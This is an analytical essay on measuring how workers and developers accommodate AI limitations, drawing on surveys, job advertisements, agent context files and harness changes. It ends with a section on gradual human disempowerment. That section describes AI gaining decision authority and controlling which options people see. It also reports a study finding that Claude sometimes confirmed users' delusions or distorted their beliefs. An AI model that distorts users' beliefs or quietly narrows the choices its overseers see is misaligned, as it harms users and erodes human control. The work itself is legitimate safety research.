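Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. About half had already used generative AI for work. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation, then estimated how AI had changed the weekly hours each task took. They also estimated their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

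AI reduced working time by an average of 3.8% among people who had used it in the previous week. But the correlation between the time they saved and the change in their output was only 0.008, so people who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day.

The Danish survey seems to contradict this, since Humlum and Vestergaard write that 85% of users report moving the time they save to other tasks. However, respondents were saying what they would expect to do if AI saved them time, not what they had done. People may sincerely expect to start another task but take a break instead.

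Asking about each task separately also shows which tasks take longer with AI. Of the 156 tasks that at least 30 people had chosen, 10 took longer on average, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or handling customer complaints. A researcher might look for accommodation in these tasks first, though Suh and Oh suggest that some of the increases come from learning the tools. But for most tasks, the answers give only the net effect on time, like the hospital measurements of ambient scribes, so they don't show the time spent checking AI's work.

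### What employers ask for in job advertisements

Job advertisements don't depend on anyone's memory, and the records go back to before ChatGPT's release. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled about 9.4 million of the more than 188 million US advertisements posted between January 2021 and June 2025. They used one language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and another to judge whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task takes without reducing quality. An advertisement's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could speed up this much, with more weight on specialized tasks.

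Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs or because they change what those jobs involve. An invented insurer shows how to separate the two. At first, half of its advertisements are for claims clerks, with an exposure of 60%, and half are for building inspectors, with an exposure of 20%. The average is 40%. Later, only 40% of the advertisements are for clerks, and their exposure has fallen to 50%, so the average is

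0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%.

If only the mix of jobs had changed, the average would have fallen by 4 points to 36%. If only the clerks' tasks had changed, it would have fallen by 5 points to 35%. These add up to 9 points, one more than the actual fall. The extra point is the interaction between the two changes, which arises because the clerks' tasks changed while the insurer was advertising fewer clerks' jobs.

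In the real data from the third quarter of 2023 onward, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, changes in the tasks within similar jobs for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for the rest. Employers were therefore rewriting jobs as well as choosing which ones to fill, and statistics that count only job titles would miss the rewriting.

Most of the rewriting probably isn't accommodation of AI's limitations. If an employer stops asking clerks to draft letters because a model drafts them well, the exposure score falls because the employer is using something AI does well. An employer who adds "check AI drafts for errors" is accommodating a limitation, but the change could raise or lower the score, depending on whether the second model rates checking as a task AI could help with. The study also has no comparison group of employers without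 AI. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT existed, around the time US interest rates rose sharply.

Their method would be easy to adapt, though. The first model already lists the tasks in each advertisement, so a researcher could have the second one flag any task that involves checking, correcting or preparing material for AI. People would need to read a sample of the flagged tasks, as Common Crawl's researchers did with their keyword matches. This would count the accommodations that employers write into new jobs, but miss any that existing staff take on without a new job description.

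### Asking people whether they check

Checking seems far more common when researchers ask about it directly. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. An open-ended question asked whether they check AI's results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, and 13% said they always check. About a quarter mentioned comparing the results with another source, such as a search engine.

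The 75% is more than ten times the rough estimate of 3% to 6% for new oversight tasks in Denmark. The surveys covered different people, and many of the Americans used AI only in their private lives. But the wording of the questions could explain much of the gap. Someone who looks up one fact before sending an email has checked AI output, but hasn't gained a new type of task and probably doesn't have a heavier workload.

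The 75% isn't a rate of accommodation either. Many respondents check because they have seen AI make mistakes, but a few said everything needs a second look, whoever or whatever produced it. One person checked every response because company policy required it. 11% said they check when something looks wrong, which won't catch errors that look right.

People's reasons for not checking are just as useful. Some used AI only for entertainment. Others checked at first and stopped once they trusted the tool, perhaps because it had improved or because they had become careless. One wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick". If that person's tool makes mistakes, someone else may have to deal with them.

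### Four questions for a better survey

A survey to measure accommodation could use the Danish sample design and the Korean practice of asking about specific tasks. The interviewer would ask everyone the first question, whether or not they use AI, and ask about the last full working week so that people can recall particular occasions.

1. **Last week, did you do any of these things because you or someone else used AI?** Check its output; correct or redo its output; prepare or reword information so that it could use it; handle something it was meant to do but couldn't; do something that wasn't practical before; none of these.
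2. **About how many minutes did each one take?** Please don't subtract any time that AI saved you.
3. **What was the main reason for doing it?** AI gets this wrong or leaves things out; AI makes it possible to do something new or faster; a rule requires it; I would do the same with a colleague's work; another reason.
4. **If AI did its part perfectly, and going back to the old way cost nothing, what would you do?** Stop doing this; do less of it; carry on as now; don't know.

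An activity would count as accommodation if the person chose the first reason in question 3 and said they would stop doing it. If they chose the first reason but said they would carry on to some extent, it would count as mixed. If they chose the second reason, it would count as capability use. A journalist who checks AI's facts only because they are often wrong is making an accommodation, while a marketer who now has time to write ten versions of an advertisement is using a capability. A teacher who looks for AI-written homework would probably choose "another reason", so that activity would count as neither.

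The second question matters because it keeps costs separate from savings. Suppose 300 of 1,000 workers report accommodations that take an average of 40 minutes a week. Spread over everyone, that is

300 × 40 / 1,000 = 12 minutes per worker,

or about 0.5% of a 37-hour week. By comparison, the savings that Suh and Oh found amount to 1.4% of working time when averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. An accommodation cost of 12 minutes would be large next to a saving of that size, but a survey that asked only about the net effect would not reveal it.

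Workers can't always give the real reason for what they do. An employee who checks drafts because of company policy would choose "a rule requires it", although her manager may have written the rule after the model made up a refund. When workers give this answer, the researcher would also need to ask their managers. On the fourth question, people may also overestimate how readily they would drop a habit.

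Before running the full survey, researchers should ask a few dozen people to explain each question in their own words, since some may think "AI" includes spellcheckers. They could then give a random half of the main sample the Danish workload question instead. If 5% of that half report new tasks and 30% of the other half report accommodations, the older wording misses most accommodations. At workplaces with event logs, researchers could also compare the minutes people report with the logged times.

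The survey would be most informative if the same people answered it again a year later and said each time which AI product they use. A single round can measure how much time people spend making up for a model's limits, but it takes repeated rounds to see whether they stop when the model gets better.

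## Testing whether adaptations disappear when models improve

The upgrade test, which checks whether people drop an adaptation once a better model arrives, has three main outcomes.

Suppose the claims office gets a model that reads letters as well as its clerks do. If the form's boxes for dates and payments only made up for misread letters, the office should drop them. The boxes for repair histories are capability use, so they should stay, and the office may add more because a better model can do more with them. If the date boxes stay even though they no longer help anyone, the likely explanation is lock-in, meaning they have become too hard to remove.

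### How to run the test

The researcher first has to find out when each organization upgraded its model. The new model's release date is only a starting point, because organizations switch at different times and some never do. A project's history may not show which model its agent used, so the researcher may have to ask the team.

Next, the researcher checks whether the limit is gone by giving the old and new models the same tasks in the same software, without the adaptation. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports such a comparison on BrowseComp, a web-search test. Each model had to summarize its own earlier work when the record grew too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The limit had shrunk, but a team whose tasks resemble the 16% that Opus 4.6 failed might still have good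 reason to keep its workaround.

The researcher then tracks the adaptation from well before the upgrade until well after it. For coding agents, *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) sets out a plan to retrieve the context file in force at every commit, including commits that didn't change the file. The researcher also needs a comparison group of adaptations to limits that the new model still has, because people sometimes delete adaptations just to tidy up.

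### An example with 1,000 projects

Suppose a coding model sometimes drops the end of a file longer than 500 lines when it edits one. A thousand projects have an instruction to edit long files in pieces. In tests without the instruction, the old model damages 30 of 200 long files and its successor damages none. (Zero out of 200 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.)

Another thousand projects have an instruction about time zones, which both models get wrong equally often. Six months after the upgrade, 900 of these projects still have the instruction. The table shows what might have happened to the instruction about long files.

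| Outcome | Old projects that still have it | New projects that add it | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accommodation fades | 350 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | Agents finish slightly sooner |
| It has become capability use | 930 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | Agents finish later |
| It is locked in | 890 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | Agents finish slightly sooner |

In the first case, the upgrade's estimated effect is

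(1,000 − 350) − (1,000 − 900) = 550 deletions,

or 55 percentage points. In the third case it is 110 − 100 = 10 deletions, or 1 point, which could easily be chance. Both estimates assume that teams were deleting the two instructions at similar rates before the upgrade.

The second case could arise if teams found that working in pieces lets several agents edit one file at once. The number of old projects with the instruction would be nearly the same as under lock-in, but the other two columns would differ. Teams that start after the upgrade have no old arrangement to dismantle, so they have little reason to add the instruction unless it helps them. The researcher would have to exclude new projects that copied the instruction from a template.

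Researchers also need to know which teams have switched models. If 300 of the 1,000 teams still use the old model, most of the 350 instructions left in the first case may still be needed.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's surroundings

Checking that a limitation has disappeared is difficult because the limitation can depend on the software around the model. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, are an example. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. An AI system has to work out each game's rules and goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

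ARC Prize reports results for two setups. The standard one gives every company's models the same minimal interface, while the adapted one uses features a company designed for its own models. The March figure comes from ARC Prize's launch paper, the July figure from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize announced the November scores, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

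| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The limit changed quickly in both columns. A study that followed an adaptation for six months from March would have spanned several model releases.

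The gap between the columns comes from two settings. In July, OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarizes old material, which is how OpenAI trains its models to work. On the public games, the adapted settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been.

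Since the model and the games are the same in both setups, the gap partly measures the value of fitting the environment to the model. The size of that value depends on how much reasoning the model does. ARC Prize's September results for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort give a gap of

98.6 − 62.7 = 35.9 percentage points,

while at low effort the gap is 98.0 − 17.5 = 80.5 points. With more reasoning at each step, the model could partly make up for the poor fit.

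But the gap only partly measures accommodation. Summarizing old material makes up for a limit on how much text the model can take in, while keeping the model's reasoning lets it use something it already does well. A person who had to forget every plan after each move would also play badly. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, and treats performance with a company's own features as a separate question.

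The upgrade test should check for the limit in the software the organization uses. An office might buy GPT-6.2 Astra but run it through an old program that discards its reasoning. The model's errors could then continue, and the office would be right to keep its workaround. The researcher also has to use the same setup before and after the upgrade. A researcher who compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the settings.

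### What AI developers have removed

The best evidence of people dropping accommodations comes from the engineers who build harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent. Anthropic describes several such changes in a March 2026 post about agents that build whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as a session approached its maximum length, so the harness cleared the session and passed notes to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so Anthropic's engineer removed the resets. The harness had also made the agent build one feature at a time. The engineer removed that rule after the release of Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for more than two hours without it.

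Two other parts stayed in the harness. Without a separate planning agent, the builder attempted less ambitious applications. A separate evaluator still caught missing features, such as a music program's record button that didn't record anything. On easier tasks, though, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense. A researcher who noted only whether a harness had an evaluator would miss that it was obsolete for some tasks and useful for others.

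The engineer first removed many parts at once. Performance fell, but it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one at a time. Researchers who test adaptations should also remove them one at a time.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an adaptation that was harder to undo. Engineers had put an agent's harness, records and working files in a single container (a sealed-off environment on a server), partly because earlier models couldn't manage several environments. Later models could, and the shared container became the obstacle because everything in it was lost if it failed. Engineers had to redesign the system to remove it. The median wait for a first response then fell by about 60%, but much of that gain came from no longer starting containers for sessions that didn't need them, which had little to do with better models.

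The largest reported cut is to the system prompt of Claude Code, the text that Anthropic sends to the model with every request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of this prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on coding tests. One removed instruction was to write no code comments by default, which was there because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt has the model write code that matches the code around it.

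Some of the text moved instead of disappearing. Anthropic put its guidance on code review into skills, which the agent loads when needed, and put instructions about tools into the tools' own descriptions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. By August 2026, Claude Code's system prompt was only 13% of its request. Its tool definitions had grown from 21,005 characters in the first release to 57,346, and the whole request was 2.3 times as long. A researcher who tracked only the system prompt would see a large accommodation vanish even though the whole request had grown.

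Prompt length is a poor measure of adaptation to a model's limitations, because a prompt can grow when the model becomes able to follow more instructions as well as when it needs more correction. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said that prompts had grown longer as early models improved, before the recent cut.

Across the five agents, developers added 306,176 characters of instructions and removed 263,685, about 86% as much. Their reasons are harder to establish, because when Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the four agents with public code, only 48% of the pull requests and separate commits behind those changes included a direct explanation for them.

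One small deletion comes close to a complete upgrade test, because the limit, the upgrade and the deletion are all on record. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the US president, because the model might otherwise deny it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the line was gone from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026. Anthropic also removed a ban on words such as "genuinely", but Willison only infers that this was because the new model no longer overused them.

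Anthropic sells these models and benefits if customers think new ones need less help. Its engineers know why they added each part of a harness and have the means to test it. Most teams lack both that knowledge and the means to test, so they may behave quite differently.

### What ordinary projects keep

Public software projects prune their context files much less. In the collection by Cardoen and colleagues, 81% of context files ever added were still there at the last snapshot. Survival alone doesn't show that a file is locked in, since many teams never revisit their files. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed.

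In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. The more commits an instruction had survived, the less likely it was to be deleted. One would expect the opposite if instructions became obsolete and teams noticed. Chakrabarti estimated that teams would never individually delete 74.5% of instructions.

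That estimate leaves out wholesale rewrites, in which a single commit removes at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. Rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all disappearances, and when they are included, about half of the instructions had gone by the end of the records. A team that starts its file afresh when it adopts a new model would make this kind of commit, so the analysis could have excluded many responses to upgrades. The analysis also measured age in commits and did not link deletions to model releases. Researchers could use the same data to check whether rewrites become more common in the weeks after a release, and whether the old instructions return. Files started growing again after a rewrite, at 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before it.

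### The economics of lock-in

Economists have studied similar persistence in technology, and the best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David describes the layout as an accommodation that kept the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. It survived after the jamming stopped because typists learned the layout employers had, and employers kept buying it because typists knew it. David cites US Navy experiments in which a rival layout, Dvorak, was so much faster that retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

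Brian Arthur showed how this can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose between two technologies one after another, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose someone gets 10 units of benefit from technology A and 6 from B, plus 0.5 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. They will pick B once its lead in adopters exceeds

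(10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8.

After that, even people who prefer A choose B, so B's lead keeps growing. Because chance determines who chooses first, the market can settle on the technology that is worse for everyone in the long run.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the main example. They found serious faults in the Navy's experiments and pointed out that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was probably involved in them. A 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. More generally, they argued that people who keep an old standard aren't making a mistake if switching would cost more than it gained.

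Their criticism applies to the upgrade test. A researcher can't infer that deleting an instruction would be an improvement just because it survived, so the table for the 1,000 projects includes the effect of deletion. For an insurer's form, the calculation would also have to include the cost of retraining clerks and changing any other software that relies on the boxes. If those costs exceed the benefit to claimants, the form is locked in, but keeping it isn't necessarily wasteful. It may still be unfair to claimants, since they do the work of filling out the form while the insurer would pay to change it.

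Deleting a line from a context file takes almost no effort, so ordinary switching costs can't explain why it stays. Chakrabarti's explanation is that teams forget why they added it. Only 0.9% of instructions had a recorded reason, and authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Testing each line separately can miss useful ones, because two lines may prevent the same error, and removing only one of them would then have no visible effect. The median file has 39 instructions, which gives 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations to test. Leaving an old line in place can be sensible when finding out whether it matters is a greater burden than keeping it.

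Outdated instructions aren't always harmless, because agents keep following them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three outdated instructions from real projects. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, and some ran checks that tested nothing, although their success rate stayed the same. These instructions were outdated because the code had changed, not because the model had improved. An instruction that guards against an error the model no longer makes could waste work in a similar way.

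### What can imitate the result

Companies often release models and software together, which makes it hard to tell why something was deleted. When Claude Code 2.0 was released with Sonnet 4.5, its system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), but the product also gained new features that day. A later release, 2.1.69, replaced 18 tool definitions with a search tool and cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release, a day later, restored the definitions. If a new model had come out on the same day as 2.1.69, the cut would have looked like the removal of an adaptation that was no longer needed. Teams that updated the software but kept the old model would make a useful comparison.

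Agents also edit their own instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic promoted a command called /doctor that trims users' context files and skills. Many deletions after that date could reflect one decision at Anthropic, much as many llms.txt files reflect one decision at Wix. If the command cuts the time-zone instruction in the example as often as the instruction about long files, the subtraction removes the command's effect. If it mainly cuts the obsolete instruction about long files, the accommodation is fading, but the software is deleting it and the team may not know.

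People may also keep an adaptation because they have come to like it. If doctors still name the sore knee aloud after their AI scribe gets a camera, researchers can't tell from the records whether they do it for the patient or out of habit. Researchers could ask them, but would learn more by watching doctors whose first scribe had a camera. If these doctors name the knee as often as colleagues who started with a microphone-only scribe, and more often than doctors without a scribe, the microphone's limits can't be the reason they do it.

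## What the indicators can tell a forecast of human disempowerment

An office that keeps a form it no longer needs may have come to depend on its AI system, or nobody may have bothered to change the form. How much this should worry a forecaster depends on what the gradual disempowerment hypothesis claims, and on which observations would be surprising if it were false.

### The argument in six steps

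*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed six-step argument for the hypothesis, covering the economy, culture and the state.

1. These systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need their work and thought. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated.
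3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying against the laws that protect them.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

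Human disempowerment requires only that managers and officials keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, and that competitors displace those who refuse. It can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

Accommodation bears mainly on the third step, for which the evidence is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, which can make them less responsive to those citizens. But even these states need people to serve as soldiers and police officers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen a society that doesn't need human work.

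Prosperity could hide disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions, so growth and average income would look healthy throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An office that can't work without its AI model today, but could hire and train clerks within a year, doesn't meet that condition.

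Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each system. The last column of the table gives one way each group of metrics could mislead.

| System | Proposed metrics | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; the amount AI spends without supervision | AI may choose suppliers within limits that people set and can change |
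| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people created; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; AI's ability to influence people emotionally | A person may have directed every detail of an AI-generated film |
| State | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Laws can get more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

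They also want researchers to track effects that cross between systems, such as AI's role in lobbying. They don't say what level of any metric should cause alarm, and they list how to tell helpful AI assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

The forecast comes closest to describing accommodation in its warning that AI-drafted law could come to favor "machine-compatibility over human understanding". A whole legal code would then resemble the insurer's form, and citizens would need an AI system to find out what the rules require of them.

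### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback from people pushing back. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier workers did.

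People also act on what they expect. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could change laws and investments before such AI exists. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development a "social singularity". He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

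Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment even if people resist, and that a government may come out stronger after suppressing a revolt.

The best reply is that people's means of resistance work because institutions need those people. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove both constraints. In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes a pattern in the objections he hears. When he says that automation could cost people their economic power, objectors answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state could stop responding to citizens, they answer that democratic culture will hold it to account. When he says that culture could drift too, they propose an economic or political fix. Each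 answer is reasonable alone, but all three safeguards weaken together as people become less necessary.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends the reply to culture, where AI could change what people want so that they never feel a loss to resist. This is possible but hard to test, because people's contentment would fit this theory and the theory that nothing is wrong equally well.

The reply shows why resistance might get weaker, but not that it would come too late. People who object while institutions still need them have bargaining power, and accommodations are evidence of whom institutions still need. A hospital whose AI scribe needs a doctor to correct every note can't do without the doctor. Researchers should therefore record acts of resistance alongside accommodations, including the dates of strikes over AI, clauses in union contracts, new laws and canceled deployments. If Jedlička is right,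 such resistance should become more common as AI spreads and should sometimes reverse that spread. If Kulveit is right, resistance should succeed less often as AI improves.

### Three explanations for a rising count

Suppose a careful study finds that the average office makes twice as many accommodations for AI's limitations as it did two years ago. This could mean that people still have leverage, because institutions need them to do what models can't, and so they can still bargain or refuse. It could also mean that institutions depend on AI, having rebuilt their work around it in ways that would be hard to reverse. Or it may be ordinary adjustment to a new tool, with no effect on who has power over whom.

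These explanations predict different things.

| Event | Leverage | Dependence | Ordinary adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff refuse to correct the model's work | Work stops and managers negotiate | Managers let the model run uncorrected | Managers find another arrangement at little cost |
| The office switches the model off for a day | Staff do the work more slowly | Staff can't do much of it, and do worse each time | Staff do the work more slowly |
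| A better model removes the limit | The accommodation goes, and so do the jobs that came with it | The accommodation stays because removing it costs too much | The accommodation goes, and people have as much say as before |
| A customer asks for an exception | Someone can grant it | Nobody has the authority or knowledge to grant it | Someone grants it as often as before |

The easiest way to test for dependence is to switch the model off. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The claims office could do this by working without its model for one day each quarter. If each clerk handles 80% of the old workload on the first such day and 40% two years later, the office has become more dependent, even if its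 form hasn't changed. The manager should measure the work per clerk, because the total would also fall if she had cut staff.

The upgrade test can distinguish dependence from leverage and ordinary adjustment, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because in both cases the accommodation disappears after the upgrade. To tell them apart, a researcher has to see what happens to the people who did the work. If the clerks who corrected drafts lose their jobs, or keep them but can no longer overrule a decision, then the model's limits were protecting their jobs or authority. A fall in accommodation could therefore be a worse sign for human influence than a rise.

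More than one explanation can be true. The clerks may have leverage over the insurer while claimants depend on a form they can't avoid. Leverage can also turn into dependence when the clerks who remember the old procedure retire. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes institutions that lose the experts they would need to take decisions back. Sahoo estimates that human capacity would fall past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those numbers come from a simulation, not data about real institutions, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as evidence about timing.

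### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux also propose measuring control directly, by tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the smallest ones have, and who those members are. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing.

Suppose any two of the claims office's three managers can approve a large payment. The smallest decisive coalitions are the three possible pairs of managers, all of them human. If the office gives one manager's vote to a model, two of the three pairs include the model. If it then lets the model approve payments alone, the model is a decisive coalition by itself.

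These steps correspond to two of the ways Moon and Boudreaux think AI reduces human agency: people lose decision-making roles, and AI systems gain them. They also describe agenda control, in which an AI system influences which options decision-makers see. This is harder to see in a count of votes. If a model screens claims and passes only some to the managers, the managers still have all three votes but never consider the other claims.

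An accommodation can have the same effect. A claim that fits no item on the form's menu may never reach a manager, even though nobody has given the model any authority. To find such cases, a researcher would have to follow a sample of unusual claims from the customer's first phone call, not just from when they enter the system.

### Using AI heavily without losing power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If programmers have AI write all of their code, for example, the adoption rate is the same whether they have lost control of their software or are building things they could never have built before.

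The objection applies to accommodation too. A shopkeeper who writes short, simple sentences so that a model can translate them into Japanese is making up for the model's limits, but she also gains customers she couldn't reach before. The coding rule usefully records who bears the burden and whether readers gain, but not whether anyone has more or less control over the result.

The post suggests several additions, including interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Interviews could reveal why people use it but would be slow to repeat across thousands of workplaces. The post also suggests using formal definitions of power, which roughly measure how well someone could achieve many different goals from their current position. It points out a problem with such definitions, since a person with a remote control for the universe isn't very powerful if she doesn't know what the buttons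 do.

A more practical suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more control than one who generates a hundred images and picks the best. Each year, a researcher could show clerks in the claims office 50 new claims and ask them what the model will decide. Falling accuracy would suggest that the clerks understand the system less well, though a model that makes fewer and stranger mistakes could also be harder to predict.

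The post also proposes asking people whether they feel disempowered, and using something like the inserted-error test to see whether they approve AI decisions without real review. A commenter notes that this test catches expected kinds of failure but can miss failures caused by the institution. A clerk may spot an error and say nothing because she would be liable for the delay, or report it to a manager who takes months to respond. A fuller test would follow each inserted error until someone fixes or drops it.

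### Existing attempts to measure disempowerment

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard whose stated subject is gradual disempowerment, collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. It is useful for noticing change, but human influence doesn't necessarily fall when AI's influence grows. If an AI system helps tenants write complaints that their landlord has to answer, AI plays a larger part in housing disputes and tenants have more power.

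The hypothesis's original proponents also list events in their *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, such as Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Such a list can catch developments that no one thought to define as an indicator, but it can't show a trend, because the number of entries depends on how hard people look and what they find striking. Diella's title also may not reflect much authority, so a researcher would want to know which of its decisions no official can overturn.

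Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index that would combine several dimensions of power. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. The index has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing its indicators through a process based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

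The proposed index would compare the influence of different groups of people and organizations, such as technology companies, academics and civil society. It would not measure whether people as a whole are losing influence. If a few executives used obedient AI systems to take power from everyone else, the index should rise sharply, although some humans would still be in control. If every group handed its decisions to AI at the same rate, the index might not move. A forecaster would need to track both how influence is divided among groups and how much of it people keep overall.

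The best data so far concern individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really her own, or acts against her values.

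A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated that potential in the rest, from none to severe. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is stalking him. In others, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

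| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Evidence that a user adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Evidence that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Under 1% |

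Sharma and colleagues think the second and third rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. The severe rate could be too high or too low. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so they could still often disagree about whether a case was moderate or severe. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 percentage points, about two-thirds of the reported rate.

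Among conversations on which users gave feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know whether the AI, its users or the kind of user who leaves feedback had changed. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, which is a serious problem for measuring disempowerment by asking people how they feel about AI.

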